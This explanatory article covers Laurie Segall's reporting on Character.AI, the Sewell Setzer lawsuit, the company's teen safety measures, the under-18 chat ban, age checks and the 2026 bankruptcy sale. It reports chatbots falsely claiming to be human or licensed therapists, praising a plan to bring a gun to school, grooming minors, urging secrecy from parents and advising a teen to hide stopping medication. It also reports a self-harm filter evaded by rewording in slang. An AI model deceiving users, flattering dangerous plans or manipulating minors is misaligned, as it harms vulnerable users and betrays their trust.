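# Laurie Segall on children, AI companions and Character.AI's safety changes for teenagers

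## Segall's 2024 reporting on Character.AI and a teenager's death

Laurie Segall is an American technology journalist. She was CNN's senior technology correspondent and a reporter for the television programme *60 Minutes*. She now runs Mostly Human Media and hosts its weekly podcast, Mostly Human. Since 2024 she has reported on AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, and on the danger she thinks they pose to children.

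Segall's 2024 reporting on Character.AI starts from the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old boy in Florida. He died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot on the service, where users talk to fictional characters, celebrities and invented people. Segall published an interview with his mother that October. Over the next two years, the company changed what teenagers could do on the service more than once. Whether Segall thought those changes were adequate depends first on what she thought was wrong in 2024.

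### Character.AI in 2024

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021 to found Character.AI. At Google they had led the engineering of Meena, a chatbot that management announced in 2020 and then held back. Barron (2025) reports in *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* that former employees remembered suicide as an especially hard subject for the Meena team, because people in despair often speak in hints and the engineers struggled to make a model respond to hints as a person would. Character.AI released its service in September 2022. By October 2024 it had more than 20 million users, according to Greenfield (2024) in *AI chatbot prompted a 14-year-old's suicide, mom's lawsuit alleges*.

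The characters' replies are written by a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict which words come next. The company or a user creates a character on top of this model by supplying a name, a picture and general instructions about who the character is. When a user sends a message, the model receives those instructions and the conversation so far, then produces a likely continuation in the character's voice.

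People who create a character on Character.AI have little control over it, according to Camille Carlton, policy director of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on the harms of technology. In the center's *What Can We Do About Abusive AI Companions Like Character.AI?* (2024), Carlton said that all the characters ran on the same underlying model. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for the boy's mother, added that her side had created characters with explicit instructions not to kiss or do anything sexual, and that the model overrode the instructions within minutes.

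Character.AI showed three dots in a bubble while a reply was on its way, as phones do when a person is typing. A notice in small type at the bottom of the screen read "Remember: Everything characters say is made up!" Users could edit a character's replies after the model had written them.

ParentsTogether Action, a parents' campaign group, notes in its report on the company that the service admitted children from the age of 13. The service relied on the age users typed in, and 60 Minutes found at the end of 2025 that they could still enter any age without proof or a parent's permission. Jain said that Apple and Google listed the app as suitable for everyone, or for ages 12 and up, until the rating rose to 17 and over shortly before the lawsuit.

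Giving a true birth date would have made little difference, because a 13-year-old got the same product as an adult. Jerry Ruoti, Character.AI's head of trust and safety, said in CBS News' October 2024 report *Florida mother files lawsuit against AI company over teen son's death*, "Today, the user experience is the same for any age."

### Sewell Setzer III and the lawsuit

Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023, shortly after his fourteenth birthday. He tried a range of characters, including teachers and therapists, and by the summer he was talking almost daily to one that played Daenerys Targaryen, a princess from the television series *Game of Thrones*. The conversations became romantic and sexual. According to Barron, Sewell gave up basketball, began getting demerits at a school where he had never been in trouble, and stayed in the hotel room with his phone on a family holiday. He died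 on 28 February 2024.

His mother, Megan Garcia, had never heard of Character.AI until a detective told her it was the last app open on his phone. She had noticed the change in him, but thought he was talking to friends, playing games and watching sports. Garcia, a lawyer, got into his account and recovered some of the conversations. About two months after his death, she wrote to Jain, who directs the Tech Justice Law Project.

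Garcia filed the complaint, *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), in federal court in Orlando on 22 October 2024. The defendants were the company, its two founders, Google and Google's parent Alphabet. Garcia's main claim was that the chatbot was a defective product, like a car with bad brakes, and that its makers were liable for the design and for failing to warn children and parents. She also wanted the company to stop using her son's data to train its models.

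Much of this was never in dispute. The boy used the service for about ten months, and the company publicly mourned "one of our users". The disputed allegations were that the chatbots caused his death, that the company knowingly marketed a sexualised product to minors, and that Google was in effect a co-creator. Google told CBS News that it had no part in developing Character.AI. Jain did not claim that the chatbot was the only thing wrong in Sewell's life and accepted that "there may have been other factors at play". No jury considered the allegations because the families' lawsuits ended in settlements, according to a company statement reported by The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026).

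### How Segall came to the story

In Mostly Human's *AI Wants to Be Your Friend. That's the Problem* (2026), Segall told Tristan Harris, founder of the Center for Humane Technology, that "your team" had introduced her to Megan Garcia. Harris replied that his staff had been expert advisors in several such cases, including Sewell's. The press release that announced the suit, Tech Justice Law Project's *New Federal Lawsuit Reveals Character.AI Chatbot's Predatory, Deceptive Practices*, had already credited the Center with "expert consultation".

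The Center also published Segall's work. On 24 October 2024, two days after the filing, its podcast *Your Undivided Attention* carried her full interview with Garcia and a conversation between Segall and Aza Raskin, the Center's other well-known voice. The interview opened Segall's new show, *Dear Tomorrow*, under the title "Grieving Mother: AI was the stranger in my home". According to the introduction to Center for Humane Technology's *When the "Person" Abusing Your Child is a Chatbot* (2024), Segall had been following the case "for months", so she must have been introduced to Garcia well before October, the month she gave from memory in 2026.

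In that introduction, the Center also argued that social media had left people addicted and distracted, and that generative AI would carry the same race further by exploiting lonely people's need for intimacy. It warned that Sewell's death might be a sign of things to come unless society set limits. Segall's remarks to CBS News that week were plainer and dealt more with the product. She called Character.AI "an AI fantasy platform" and said that many teenagers were using it, but that most parents had probably not heard of it because so many of its users were between 18 and 25. She reserved judgement on the safety features the company had just promised.

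So one organisation advised the plaintiff's lawyers, led the reporter to the plaintiff and broadcast the result. Reporters often reach grieving families this way, and the conversations are still real, but the arrangement raises a question about selection, which is evident in at least one place. In 2026 Segall recalled reading "all the transcripts" and finding them "terrifying". She said the chatbot was highly sexualised, became manipulative as the boy withdrew from other people, and asked about his plans when he spoke of ending his life "instead of trying to get him to a human".

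The record is more mixed than that. Jain, who had reason to stress the worst, said the Daenerys character sometimes tried to dissuade Sewell and at other times pressed him about his intentions. Barron found a September 2023 conversation in which a therapist character pleaded with Sewell and suggested he talk to family, friends or a suicide hotline. He answered that it didn't understand. The word "all" is also too strong, because Garcia had recovered only part of what her son wrote.

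Defending the company, Ruoti told CBS News that Sewell had rewritten some of the replies to make them explicit, and that "the most sexually graphic responses" were his and not the character's. If that is correct, anyone reading the logs needs to know which lines he changed. But it would also mean that the service let a 14-year-old use it to write pornography. The defence covers only the sexual material, not the months of declared love or the replies about suicide.

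### The psychologist and the school bully

Segall's second source, the service itself, was independent of the plaintiff. Her team opened accounts and talked to the characters.

One of these characters was a psychologist. Segall told CBS News in October 2024 that it would "oftentimes" claim to be a trained medical professional. The team also asked a character whether it was human, and it answered that it was a human sitting behind a screen. In May 2026, Segall added that the testers had told the psychologist they knew it was not real, but it kept insisting it was a real, licensed therapist. The notice saying that everything was made up stayed on the screen throughout.

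Segall told another chatbot, a school bully, that she was thinking of bringing a gun to school, to see how it would respond. At first it told her not to. About four messages later, by her recollection, it told her she was "really brave".

She explained the change by saying that these systems are designed "to go in the direction that you want to go in". The usual term is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users and praise them whatever they say. The drift is not surprising, because the model is not bound by its first answer, and by the fifth message a user who keeps returning to one idea has written much of the text the model continues from. Another possible explanation is that the character was a bully, and a model playing a bully may egg people on because the role calls for it. "Brave" is an odd compliment from a bully, so Segall's reading seems more likely than role-play alone,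 but a single conversation cannot settle it.

Segall ran these trials as a reporter. She published no protocol or count of conversations, and she told the bully story from memory. Users made many of the characters, so one psychologist character may have quite different instructions from another, and the same character can answer the same message differently each time. Her results therefore don't measure how often a teenager would have met such replies.

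They do establish that the replies were possible, on a service that was open to 13-year-olds and made no distinction between them and adults. With 20 million users, even an uncommon fault can reach many children. The bully test also shows that sending one alarming message is not enough to test the service, because a tester who stopped there would have recorded a pass.

Other accounts give the psychologist result some support. Jain said that therapist characters insisted within minutes that they were real, and that one claimed to have a PhD. Carlton pointed to "endless" app-store reviews from people who believed they were talking to a human. Neither Jain nor Carlton is neutral, but the reviews were public, and Segall had herself seen young people online trading theories about whether the characters were real.

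### Why a notice was not enough

Segall used the psychologist test to make an argument about warnings. The company told users the truth in small type that never changed, but its character told them the opposite in the conversation itself, whenever they raised doubts. Users had to decide which of the company's two messages to believe, and Segall worried about teenagers having to make that decision, telling Harris, "Imagine our 14, 15-year-olds."

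Segall's first point is hard to fault, since a warning is weak if the product itself contradicts it. She offered no evidence for her second, that teenagers resist less well than adults, beyond an appeal to imagination. Others have tried to provide some. Carlton cited the unfinished development of the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain most involved in judgement and self-control. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a group that advises parents on media, told Greenfield that teenagers, and boys in particular, are especially prone to over-reliance on technology. However, Jain admitted that during testing the adults on her team, who were looking for this deception, sometimes wondered whether a person had taken over. This makes it more plausible that a child would be fooled, but also suggests that the problem isn't limited to children.

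Sewell's case does not fit the argument neatly, because he could state what the notice was meant to teach him. When his mother asked whom he was talking to, he told her that it was "just an AI bot", not a person. Garcia recounted this to the *New York Times* reporter Kevin Roose, and Greenfield repeats it. Yet Sewell wrote about Daenerys in his journal as though she were real, and Jain believes he felt he had failed to protect her. He seems to have known what the chatbot was and to have loved it anyway. His answer also misled his mother, who was relieved to hear that he wasn't talking to a person.

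If so, deception was only part of the problem. A bigger or better-worded notice might stop a teenager from mistaking a chatbot for a licensed therapist, but it would do much less for one who already knew it wasn't one.

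## Warnings, a teen model and reports to parents, October 2024 to September 2025

Character.AI nevertheless began with notices. On 23 October 2024, the day after Garcia filed her lawsuit, the company posted its condolences on X with a link to a list of safety features. Fortune printed the statement in full. According to Blockchain.News, which summarised the list, a pop-up about suicide prevention was already in use. The company promised the other features, which were a reworded disclaimer, a notice after an hour of chatting and a separate model for users under 18, and delivered them over the next three months. In March 2025 it added Parental Insights, a weekly report to parents.

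### The suicide-prevention pop-up

When the system detects words related to suicide or self-harm, a pop-up directs the user to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, an American crisis helpline, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*. The user can close the pop-up and keep talking to the same character. Reporters did this in December 2025 for CBS News' *A mom thought her daughter was texting friends before her suicide* (2025). They told a chatbot they wanted to die, dismissed the link, and kept talking for as long as they liked while still expressing distress.

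A keyword trigger also misses much of what people say indirectly, a problem Google's engineers had run into with Meena. When Morgan Sung tested the service for KQED, the pop-up appeared only after an explicit statement of suicidal intent. It did not appear for other dangers, such as when one character told Sung that it was fine to drive on cannabis and ecstasy.

On accounts registered to children, the service sometimes also blocked the user's message. In a 2025 test by ParentsTogether Action, a researcher posing as a 13-year-old typed a description of self-harm. The service blocked the message and offered a helpline. The researcher then wrote the same thing in internet slang, and the character, Eeyore from *Winnie-the-Pooh*, replied that it sounded nice.

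60 Minutes reported on Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado. Its staff read more than 300 pages of her conversations with Hero, a chatbot based on a video-game character. She first told it about trouble with friends and difficult classes, and later told it 55 times that she felt suicidal. The report can seem to prove that the pop-up failed. Her parents said the chatbots did not respond adequately to her pleas for help. They had monitored her life online but had never heard of the app, and her mother thought she was texting friends.

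But Juliana died about two years before the December 2025 broadcast, so her conversations took place roughly a year before the pop-up was introduced and are evidence about the service without it. If she spoke plainly, as the count of 55 suggests, a keyword trigger would probably have caught many of those messages, and a helpline number might have mattered to her. She could also have closed the pop-up every time without her parents finding out. In December 2024 parents still had no clear way to know that a child used the service, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024).

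### The new disclaimer and the one-hour notice

Character.AI replaced its old line about everything being made up with a fuller reminder that the characters are not real people. It also added a notice telling users when they had chatted for an hour. Both were in place by January 2025, according to a company statement in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Is a Chatbot Responsible for her Son's Death?* (2025).

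A disclaimer appears without a trigger, but users can ignore it and characters can contradict it, as Segall had found with her psychologist chatbot. Character.AI had improved its notice, but characters on accounts registered to children were still denying it in the summer of 2025. An "Autism Therapist" told a supposed 13-year-old that it was a real person with years of training, and cited a degree in economics as its credential. A supposed 15-year-old told a chatbot playing the American football player Patrick Mahomes that his mother had called it an AI. The chatbot answered that she must be losing her mind.

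The one-hour notice appears only after a continuous session of that length, and Axios noted that users could dismiss it. A teenager who chats for fifty minutes, has dinner and comes back might never see it. Messages from the characters also undercut the notice. When the ParentsTogether researchers took breaks, many characters urged them to return, and an art-teacher character sent several emails after one researcher stopped answering it.

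### The teen model

Character.AI announced the teen model on 12 December 2024. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Garcia's lawyers had filed a second suit against the company three days earlier, in a federal court in Texas. The company said it had been developing the model for the past month.

The teen model was a larger change than the notices because it altered what the chatbots wrote. In October the company had said that the experience was the same at any age. Now it ran two versions of its language model and chose between them by the age on the account. The teen version put "more conservative" limits on replies, especially romantic ones, according to The Verge's *Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens*. According to the company's guidelines, which ConductAtlas has archived, the limits rely partly on classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories.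 They filter sensitive material out of the model's replies, and the ones for teenagers are stricter. Teenagers also had access to a narrower set of characters.

The Verge also reported that Character.AI no longer let minors edit a character's replies. Ruoti had argued that Sewell wrote the most explicit lines himself, which the editing tool would have let him do.

Under the teen model, a 13-year-old could still talk for hours to a character that played a friend, a therapist or a boyfriend. The company was betting that it could keep the relationship and filter out the dangerous parts. That is harder than blocking a list of words, because a reply that is harmless by itself can be harmful as part of a long romantic exchange.

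### Parental Insights

The last of these changes, Parental Insights, came on 25 March 2025, according to Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025). It is a weekly email that gives a parent the teenager's average daily time on the website and the app, the characters the teenager talks to most, and the time spent with each. THE Journal's *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) reports that the email does not show the conversations.

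The teenager has to set up the reports by opening a tab in the account's preferences and entering a parent's email address. ParentsTogether's researchers found that the option did not appear when they created teen accounts, so a child had to look for it. A teenager could ask to remove the address, but the parent had to confirm the request, according to company instructions archived by ConductAtlas. In what seems to be a later version, either the teenager or the adult can switch the reports off at any time, and the adult sees less than before, only screen time, according to a help page from k-ID, which supplies age and parental-consent tools.

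There is a case for leaving out the conversations, since teenagers have some claim to privacy and few would invite a parent who was going to read everything. The names and hours alone could still be useful. If Garcia had received such an email in the autumn of 2023, she would have seen how much of his day her son spent with a character called Daenerys, and she might have been less reassured by the words "just an AI bot". But she would not have learned that the conversations were sexual or that he had talked about suicide.

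However, she would have received it only if he had chosen to send it. Juliana's parents did not know the app existed, and a feature that depends on the child's invitation does not help parents in that position. Users noticed this immediately. One wrote on Reddit, "Good thing my parents don't know what Character.AI is," in a comment that Futurism quoted.

### Why the teen features depended on a typed-in birth date

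The pop-up and the disclaimer applied to users of any age, but the teen model, the ban on editing replies and Parental Insights applied only to teenagers, whom the service identified by the birth date they entered. A 15-year-old who typed an earlier year got the adult model, could still edit replies and had no teen account for a parent to follow. Teenagers who most wanted romantic or violent conversations had the most reason to lie, because the adult version was less restricted.

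A company spokesperson told CBS News in December 2024 that the site stopped people who failed the age check from trying again. This safeguard blocks a 12-year-old who gives their real age and then tries a false one, but not one who lies the first time or a 15-year-old who claims to be 18.

The service also did not reliably act on what children said about themselves. One ParentsTogether researcher used an account registered to a 13-year-old but told every character that she was 12, below the minimum age, and the characters kept talking to her. The company relied on self-declared age until October 2025, when it announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors.

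### What Segall said at the time

Segall said little publicly about these changes. In her October 2024 remarks to CBS News, she reserved judgement on the promised features. Her conversation with Raskin came out one day after the company's statement, and the summary published by the Center for Humane Technology does not discuss any of the company's measures. The teen model and Parental Insights came later, and she seems to have made no public comment on either when it appeared.

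Segall's caution was reasonable in October 2024, when Character.AI had promised most of the safety changes on its list but not yet made them. By the following summer, some were in place and could be tested.

### The ParentsTogether Action study

*Darling, Please Come Back Soon*, released in September 2025, is the fullest test of the service with the teen features in place. ParentsTogether Action produced it with another campaign group, Heat Initiative. Adult researchers invented five children aged 12 to 15 and opened an account for each with a minor's birth date. For each child, they picked ten characters that suited the child's interests and had at least 5,000 previous interactions. They talked to each of the 50 characters for fifteen minutes and stated the child's age within the first five minutes, so the age was given in both the account and the conversation.

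Twenty-six characters went on to a second round, with conversations of 30 to 60 minutes. The researchers kept those that offered ideas of their own, asked questions and followed the user's topics, and dropped the ones that gave perfunctory answers. In about 50 hours altogether they logged 669 harmful interactions, or roughly one every five minutes. They counted each reply with harmful content as one interaction and sorted the replies into five categories:

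| Category | Replies logged |
|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 |
| Violence, harm to self and harm to others | 98 |
| Mental health risks | 58 |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 |

In the largest category, which the teen model was supposed to deal with, characters with adult personas flirted with, kissed and declared love to users who had said they were 12 or 14. Several told the users to hide the relationship from their parents. Elsewhere, a chatbot playing Rey from *Star Wars* advised a user presented as a 13-year-old with depression to stop taking her prescribed medication and explained how to hide it.

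The filters stopped several characters when a scene became explicitly sexual. In one of these conversations, the character, a 21-year-old artist talking to a 12-year-old girl, then urged her to move to a "private chat", although the chat was already private. ParentsTogether compared this to the way sexual predators move children from public sites to private channels. The simplest explanation is that the filter caught explicit wording but not the courtship that led up to it.

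ParentsTogether Action campaigns on children's safety and wanted a result that would move parents and lawmakers, so its choices need some scrutiny. The categories are broad enough to include "excessive praise", cuddling and asking for more time together, and a compliment counts as much towards the total as advice to stop taking medication. Researchers raised sensitive subjects themselves in some conversations, and the second round favoured the more forthcoming characters. The group doesn't describe any check on whether two people would have scored the same reply the same way. One conversation per character in each round would come to 38.5 hours at most, so either some characters had more than one long conversation or the reported total of 50 hours is too high.

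For these reasons, 669 is a poor estimate of what an ordinary teenager would encounter in 50 hours. The study also had no adult accounts for comparison and no results from before December 2024, so it cannot show whether the teen model made things better, though the model may have done so. But the group published its full transcripts, so anyone can check the worst examples, which don't depend on how the researchers defined their categories. In one, a filter meant to keep romance away from minors let through a 34-year-old teacher's declaration of feelings for a 12-year-old pupil.

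ParentsTogether concluded that only verified adults should be able to use Character.AI. In its own risk assessment, Common Sense Media advised against all AI companions for people under 18. When 60 Minutes featured the ParentsTogether study that December, Character.AI declined an interview. Its spokesperson offered sympathy to the families who were suing and said, "we have always prioritized safety for all users", but the published part of that statement does not address the 669 replies.

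## The end of open-ended chat for under-18s and the problem of checking age

On 29 October 2025, the month after ParentsTogether released its study, Character.AI announced that it would close open-ended chat to users under 18. Open-ended chat is free-form, continuing conversation with a chatbot character, and Sewell and Juliana had used the service for this. Earlier teen features had restricted it but left it available. Because age now determined whether someone could use open-ended chat at all, knowing a user's age became far more important.

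### The phase-out

Character.AI immediately limited teenagers to two hours of chat a day. The company said it would lower the limit over the following weeks and end their chats by 25 November, according to Nolan (2025) in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. Teenagers could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters.

The main replacement, Stories, launched around the deadline. Roth (2025), in *Character.AI launches Stories for teens after banning them from chats*, describes it as a structured format like a choose-your-own-adventure book. This format gives teenagers much less room to steer a character into a romance or spend an evening confiding in it, which also makes Stories a poor substitute for anyone who came to the service for company.

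Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users, and its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said that fewer than 10% of them reported being under 18, according to Edwards (2025) in *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. That would be fewer than two million teenagers. The company was closing only open-ended chat to them, although SiliconANGLE (2025) wrote that they would leave the app. The true number of minors was almost certainly higher, because the figure leaves out those who had claimed to be adults, and the company now had to identify them too.

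### Why the company gave up on filtered chat

The company said in its announcement that news reports and regulators had raised questions about what teenagers might encounter in chats. It also mentioned a concern, quoted by SiliconANGLE, about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly".

This was a change of position from the teen model. The company now accepted that the relationship might do harm even if every reply was acceptable, a problem that filtering replies cannot fix.

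In a Mashable interview that ccstartup reposted, Anand denied that the ban was a response to specific safety concerns. He called the ban "the right thing to do" while the long-term effects on teenagers were unknown, and pointed out that OpenAI had acknowledged that long conversations can become unpredictable. Futurism noted that the announcement mentioned neither the lawsuits nor any internal safety research.

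The company had other reasons to act. Nolan reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection regulator, was examining how chatbots from seven companies, including Character.AI, affected children. Several families were also suing the company. A defendant has good reason to call such a decision a precaution, because plaintiffs could use an admission of specific danger against it. Anand's explanation may still have been sincere, but without published research, outsiders could not tell whether the company had seen harm in its own data.

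### How Character.AI decides who is under 18

Age assurance means any method of estimating or checking a user's age. Until the ban, Character.AI relied on the weakest method, self-declared age.

Character.AI still starts with a user's stated birth date, but it no longer accepts an adult one without further checks. It built its own model to estimate whether a user is an adult. According to *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*, a report by The Verge, the model uses the type of characters a user chooses to talk to, together with other data. Edwards adds that the company uses conversations and other activity on the platform. PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology site that follows faults in apps, also lists login information and signals from third parties.

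If the system classifies the user as an adult, nothing happens, and the user may never know about the check. If it flags the account as possibly belonging to a minor, the user can dispute this by taking a selfie. The service asks for an identity document only if the selfie check fails. The document goes to Persona, an outside company that checks identities and deletes the document after a week. Character.AI says it never sees the document.

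Users therefore have to prove their age with a document only at the last step, so most adults don't have to hand over a passport or driving licence. But a 15-year-old whom the model classifies as an adult never has to take a selfie or show a document, so the system can't find minors the model misses.

### Minors who pass as adults and adults who are treated as minors

Sewell's choice of characters shows how hard the model's task is. Choosing teachers might suggest that a user is a school pupil, but many adults would also choose therapists or a princess from *Game of Thrones*.

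What users write is probably a better clue to their age than the characters they pick, but the service had a poor record of acting on it. The ParentsTogether researcher told every character that she was 12 and could carry on chatting. Nolan describes a similar test from October 2025 by The Bureau of Investigative Journalism. An adult reporter told a chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that she was a child, and it continued to flirt with her. The new model could in principle pick up such statements, but people use the service for role-play, so the age they state may belong to a character they are playing.

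The opposite mistake, treating adults as minors, appeared within weeks. In mid-November, PiunikaWeb reported complaints from adults who could not find the option to prove their age, even after logging out, clearing their data and updating the app. A moderator referred them to a help page, which explained that the company was introducing the option gradually, so these users could not yet appeal.

Complaints do not measure how common the mistake was, because adults whom the system judged correctly had nothing to complain about. But even an accurate model would wrongly flag many adults on a service this size. If 18 million of the 20 million users were adults and the model wrongly flagged 2% of them, 360,000 adults would lose their chats. The 2% is illustrative, since the company does not seem to have published an error rate.

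An age-estimation model typically gives each account a likelihood of belonging to a minor, and the company has to decide how high that likelihood must be before the service acts. A lower threshold catches more teenagers but also annoys more paying adults who are mistaken for minors. Unless the company improves the model, it can reduce one kind of mistake only by accepting more of the other. A company that earns money from subscriptions has an incentive to set the threshold high.

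On 25 November, the day of the deadline, PiunikaWeb reported that the age checks were running only in the United States, and only for some users there. People in Brazil, Canada and New Zealand said they had noticed no change. This is limited evidence, because a user correctly classified as an adult would notice no change either. But if the checks were limited to the United States, a teenager elsewhere who had given a false birth date could keep using open-ended chat.

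60 Minutes found the next month that users could still get in by lying about their age at sign-up. This does not show that the model failed later, because it needs some activity to estimate a user's age. A new account has little or none, so a teenager who opens one with a false birth date probably gets at least some time in adult chat.

Nobody seems to have published a test in 2026 of how often Character.AI misjudges age. A proper test would be hard to run from outside, since adults would have to imitate teenagers convincingly and long enough to mislead the model. The details of the "private chat" conversation that Brinsa describes in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* match the one that ParentsTogether logged before the ban, so it does not appear to be such a test.

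In a complaint on Şikayetvar, *Character AI Age Verification Error Blocks My Messages*, a user wrote on 24 March that every chat stopped after about an hour and reopened only hours later. A notice invited users over 18 to verify their age, but the check failed with an error. The complaint gives no year, but it must date from 2026, because the company announced its age checks in October 2025. If the complaint is accurate, then four months after the deadline the service still let at least one person it had not accepted as an adult chat for about an hour at a time. A single anonymous complaint is weak evidence, but it raises doubts about whether the ban was complete everywhere.

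### What Segall said about the ban

Between October and December 2025, Segall seems to have made no public statement about the ban or about age verification. In 2026 an MIT researcher criticised how the company had ended the chats while a guest on Segall's podcast, but that was the guest's opinion. For the teenagers the company identified, the ban ended the kind of conversation that had alarmed Segall in her own tests.

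### Too late and too sudden

For Garcia, the ban came too late. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Character.AI Bans Teen Chats with Chatbots* attributes a similar view to a victim's mother, that the damage was already done. Sewell had been dead for twenty months when the company announced it. If the rule had existed when he joined at 14, and he had given his real age, he could not have had his conversations with Daenerys.

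Character.AI could also have closed chat at any time to the teenagers who had given their true age, since this needed no new technology. In September 2025, researchers at Georgetown's law school published *Willful Disregard Knowledge Standard CPA*, on a Colorado privacy law that puts extra duties on platforms that know a user is a minor or wilfully disregard it. They studied Character.AI, Roblox and TikTok and identified five age-related practices on such platforms, including self-declared age and age data in network traffic.

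Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, calls the company's approach "deeply reactive". The timing supports this, since the first safety list came a day after Garcia's suit and the teen model three days after the second suit. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several other families' cases, so no court ruled on whether the company should have acted earlier.

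Child-safety advocates praised the ban, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) also reports questions about how the company would check ages. Jain, Garcia's lawyer, called the ban a "good first step" in a statement to Fortune. She said the company had not explained how it would verify age or protect privacy while doing so. She also objected that it had kept the design features that make users emotionally dependent, which affect adults too. This objection is strong because teenagers whom the model fails to identify as minors, and anyone who turns 18, get the same product as before.

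Jain also worried about what would happen to teenagers who suddenly lost a chatbot they depended on. Jodi Halpern, a bioethics professor at Berkeley, asked California for a public service announcement. She warned that some teenagers might harm themselves or attempt suicide, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. A company spokesperson, Cassie Lawrence, answered that Character.AI had consulted experts in teen online safety, reduced the hours teenagers could chat before the cut-off and offered lists of other forums and mental health resources.

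Garcia's complaint and Halpern's are compatible, because the longer the company let teenagers form these attachments, the more painful it became to end them. A gradual reduction was better than closing the chats overnight, but four weeks is not long for a teenager who has talked to the same character every day for a year.

### The case against bans and age checks

Ambrose (2026), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objects to age verification and blanket bans. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, she argues that these measures were ineffective on social media and that lawmakers are now copying them for chatbots. She thinks bans cut children off from useful tools, and she prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

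Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* takes the opposite view. It recommends that companies keep companions away from under-18s and not rely only on the age users declare. It also recommends examining companions for emotional dependency and manipulation, as well as for the topics they will discuss. If dependency is the main danger, blocking particular topics will not address it.

Character.AI's history also counts against Ambrose's alternative, at least for companions. The company had already tried targeted safeguards and a parental report, and both depended largely on teenagers' honesty. Special protection for minors requires identifying them, so Ambrose's preferred measures still face the problem of checking age.

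Her argument about useful tools is stronger for general-purpose chatbots, which teenagers use for schoolwork. Companies can adapt these chatbots for teenagers and still check age. Koh (2026), in *Mandate Age Checks on AI Chatbots to Protect Minors*, describes a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that OpenAI launched that August. OpenAI also gives this version to registered users whom its system identifies as under 18. Koh still wanted governments to make age checks compulsory. Character.AI's ban covered much less than all of a teenager's access to AI, and it left the creative tools open.

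Checking age also raises privacy concerns. Character.AI's method requires few identity documents because it analyses what people do and write on the service, where they confide a great deal. That became more worrying on 12 October 2026, when the company announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had filed for bankruptcy and would look for a buyer. Brinsa lists the app, the AI models, the user accounts and the chats among the things for sale.

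North Carolina's attorney general and 41 others objected to Character.AI's bankruptcy sale, which included chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). The court ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data. In *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, Jones (2026) wanted the court to pause the sale until it established whether the company had any right to the data.

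If Persona deletes identity documents after a week, as the company says, a buyer should not get them. The buyer could get the conversations, but Character.AI would have stored those even without age checks. The sale is therefore a better argument against keeping children's chats for years than against age checks, though it does show that a company's privacy promises may mean little once it runs out of money.

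### The law and the new owner

On 2 December 2026, the company named Smirks and Pangs as the winning bidder for the platform (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The company's new chief executive, Colin Adams, said the buyer was committed to upholding the service's safety standards. The sale still faced a court hearing that month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business...* (2026). The ban on open-ended chat was the old owner's policy, so its future depends partly on what the law requires.

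In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the GUARD Act the day before Character.AI announced its ban. It would make companies verify users' ages and keep minors away from AI companions, but it does not appear to have become law by December 2026. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) called federal action uncertain in June. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee advanced four child-safety proposals in August, some of them on chatbots, and that the proposals conflicted with a package the House had already passed. California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires companion services to have a procedure for suicidal users and to remind those they know to be minors to take breaks, but it does not require age verification. New York's law on AI companions, in effect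 since November 2025, requires a similar procedure for suicidal users and regular reminders that the chatbot is not human. Neither law would stop the new owner from reopening chat to teenagers. Common Sense Media has supported further bills in New York to protect minors. McQue's *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (2026) reports that technology companies have tried to shape state rules so that some of their main products are exempt.

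## Segall's 2026 case about children and AI companions

In May 2026, about six months after Character.AI closed open-ended chat to teenagers, Segall devoted two consecutive episodes of her podcast, *Mostly Human*, to AI companions. The first, on 7 May, was a conversation with Tristan Harris. The second, *My AI Boyfriend*, came out a week later, with Pat Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab and three of his colleagues.

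Segall's argument about young people is spread across the two episodes. She argues that people want to be seen, and that a chatbot that always agrees with them makes them feel seen without "friction", her word for the disagreement, rejection and effort that come with other people. In her view, a young person who learns about relationships this way will be unprepared for rejection, and companies have little reason to weaken users' attachment to chatbots because they make money from it.

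Segall's guests mostly agreed with her. Harris's organisation had introduced her to Garcia, and Pataranutaporn had already been a guest on the organisation's podcast, in an episode that MIT Media Lab's *Echo Chambers of One* (2025) describes. Segall's episodes are therefore a good record of what she thinks, but nobody in them challenged her very hard.

### Wanting to be seen

Segall bases the first step of her case on her career of interviewing people. "We just want to be seen," she told Harris, using herself as an example. She talks to ChatGPT "all the time" about her business and a relative's illness, and her husband jokes that it is the third in their relationship. In the second episode, she said that with AI "we scroll for intimacy", whereas people scroll through social media for a dopamine hit.

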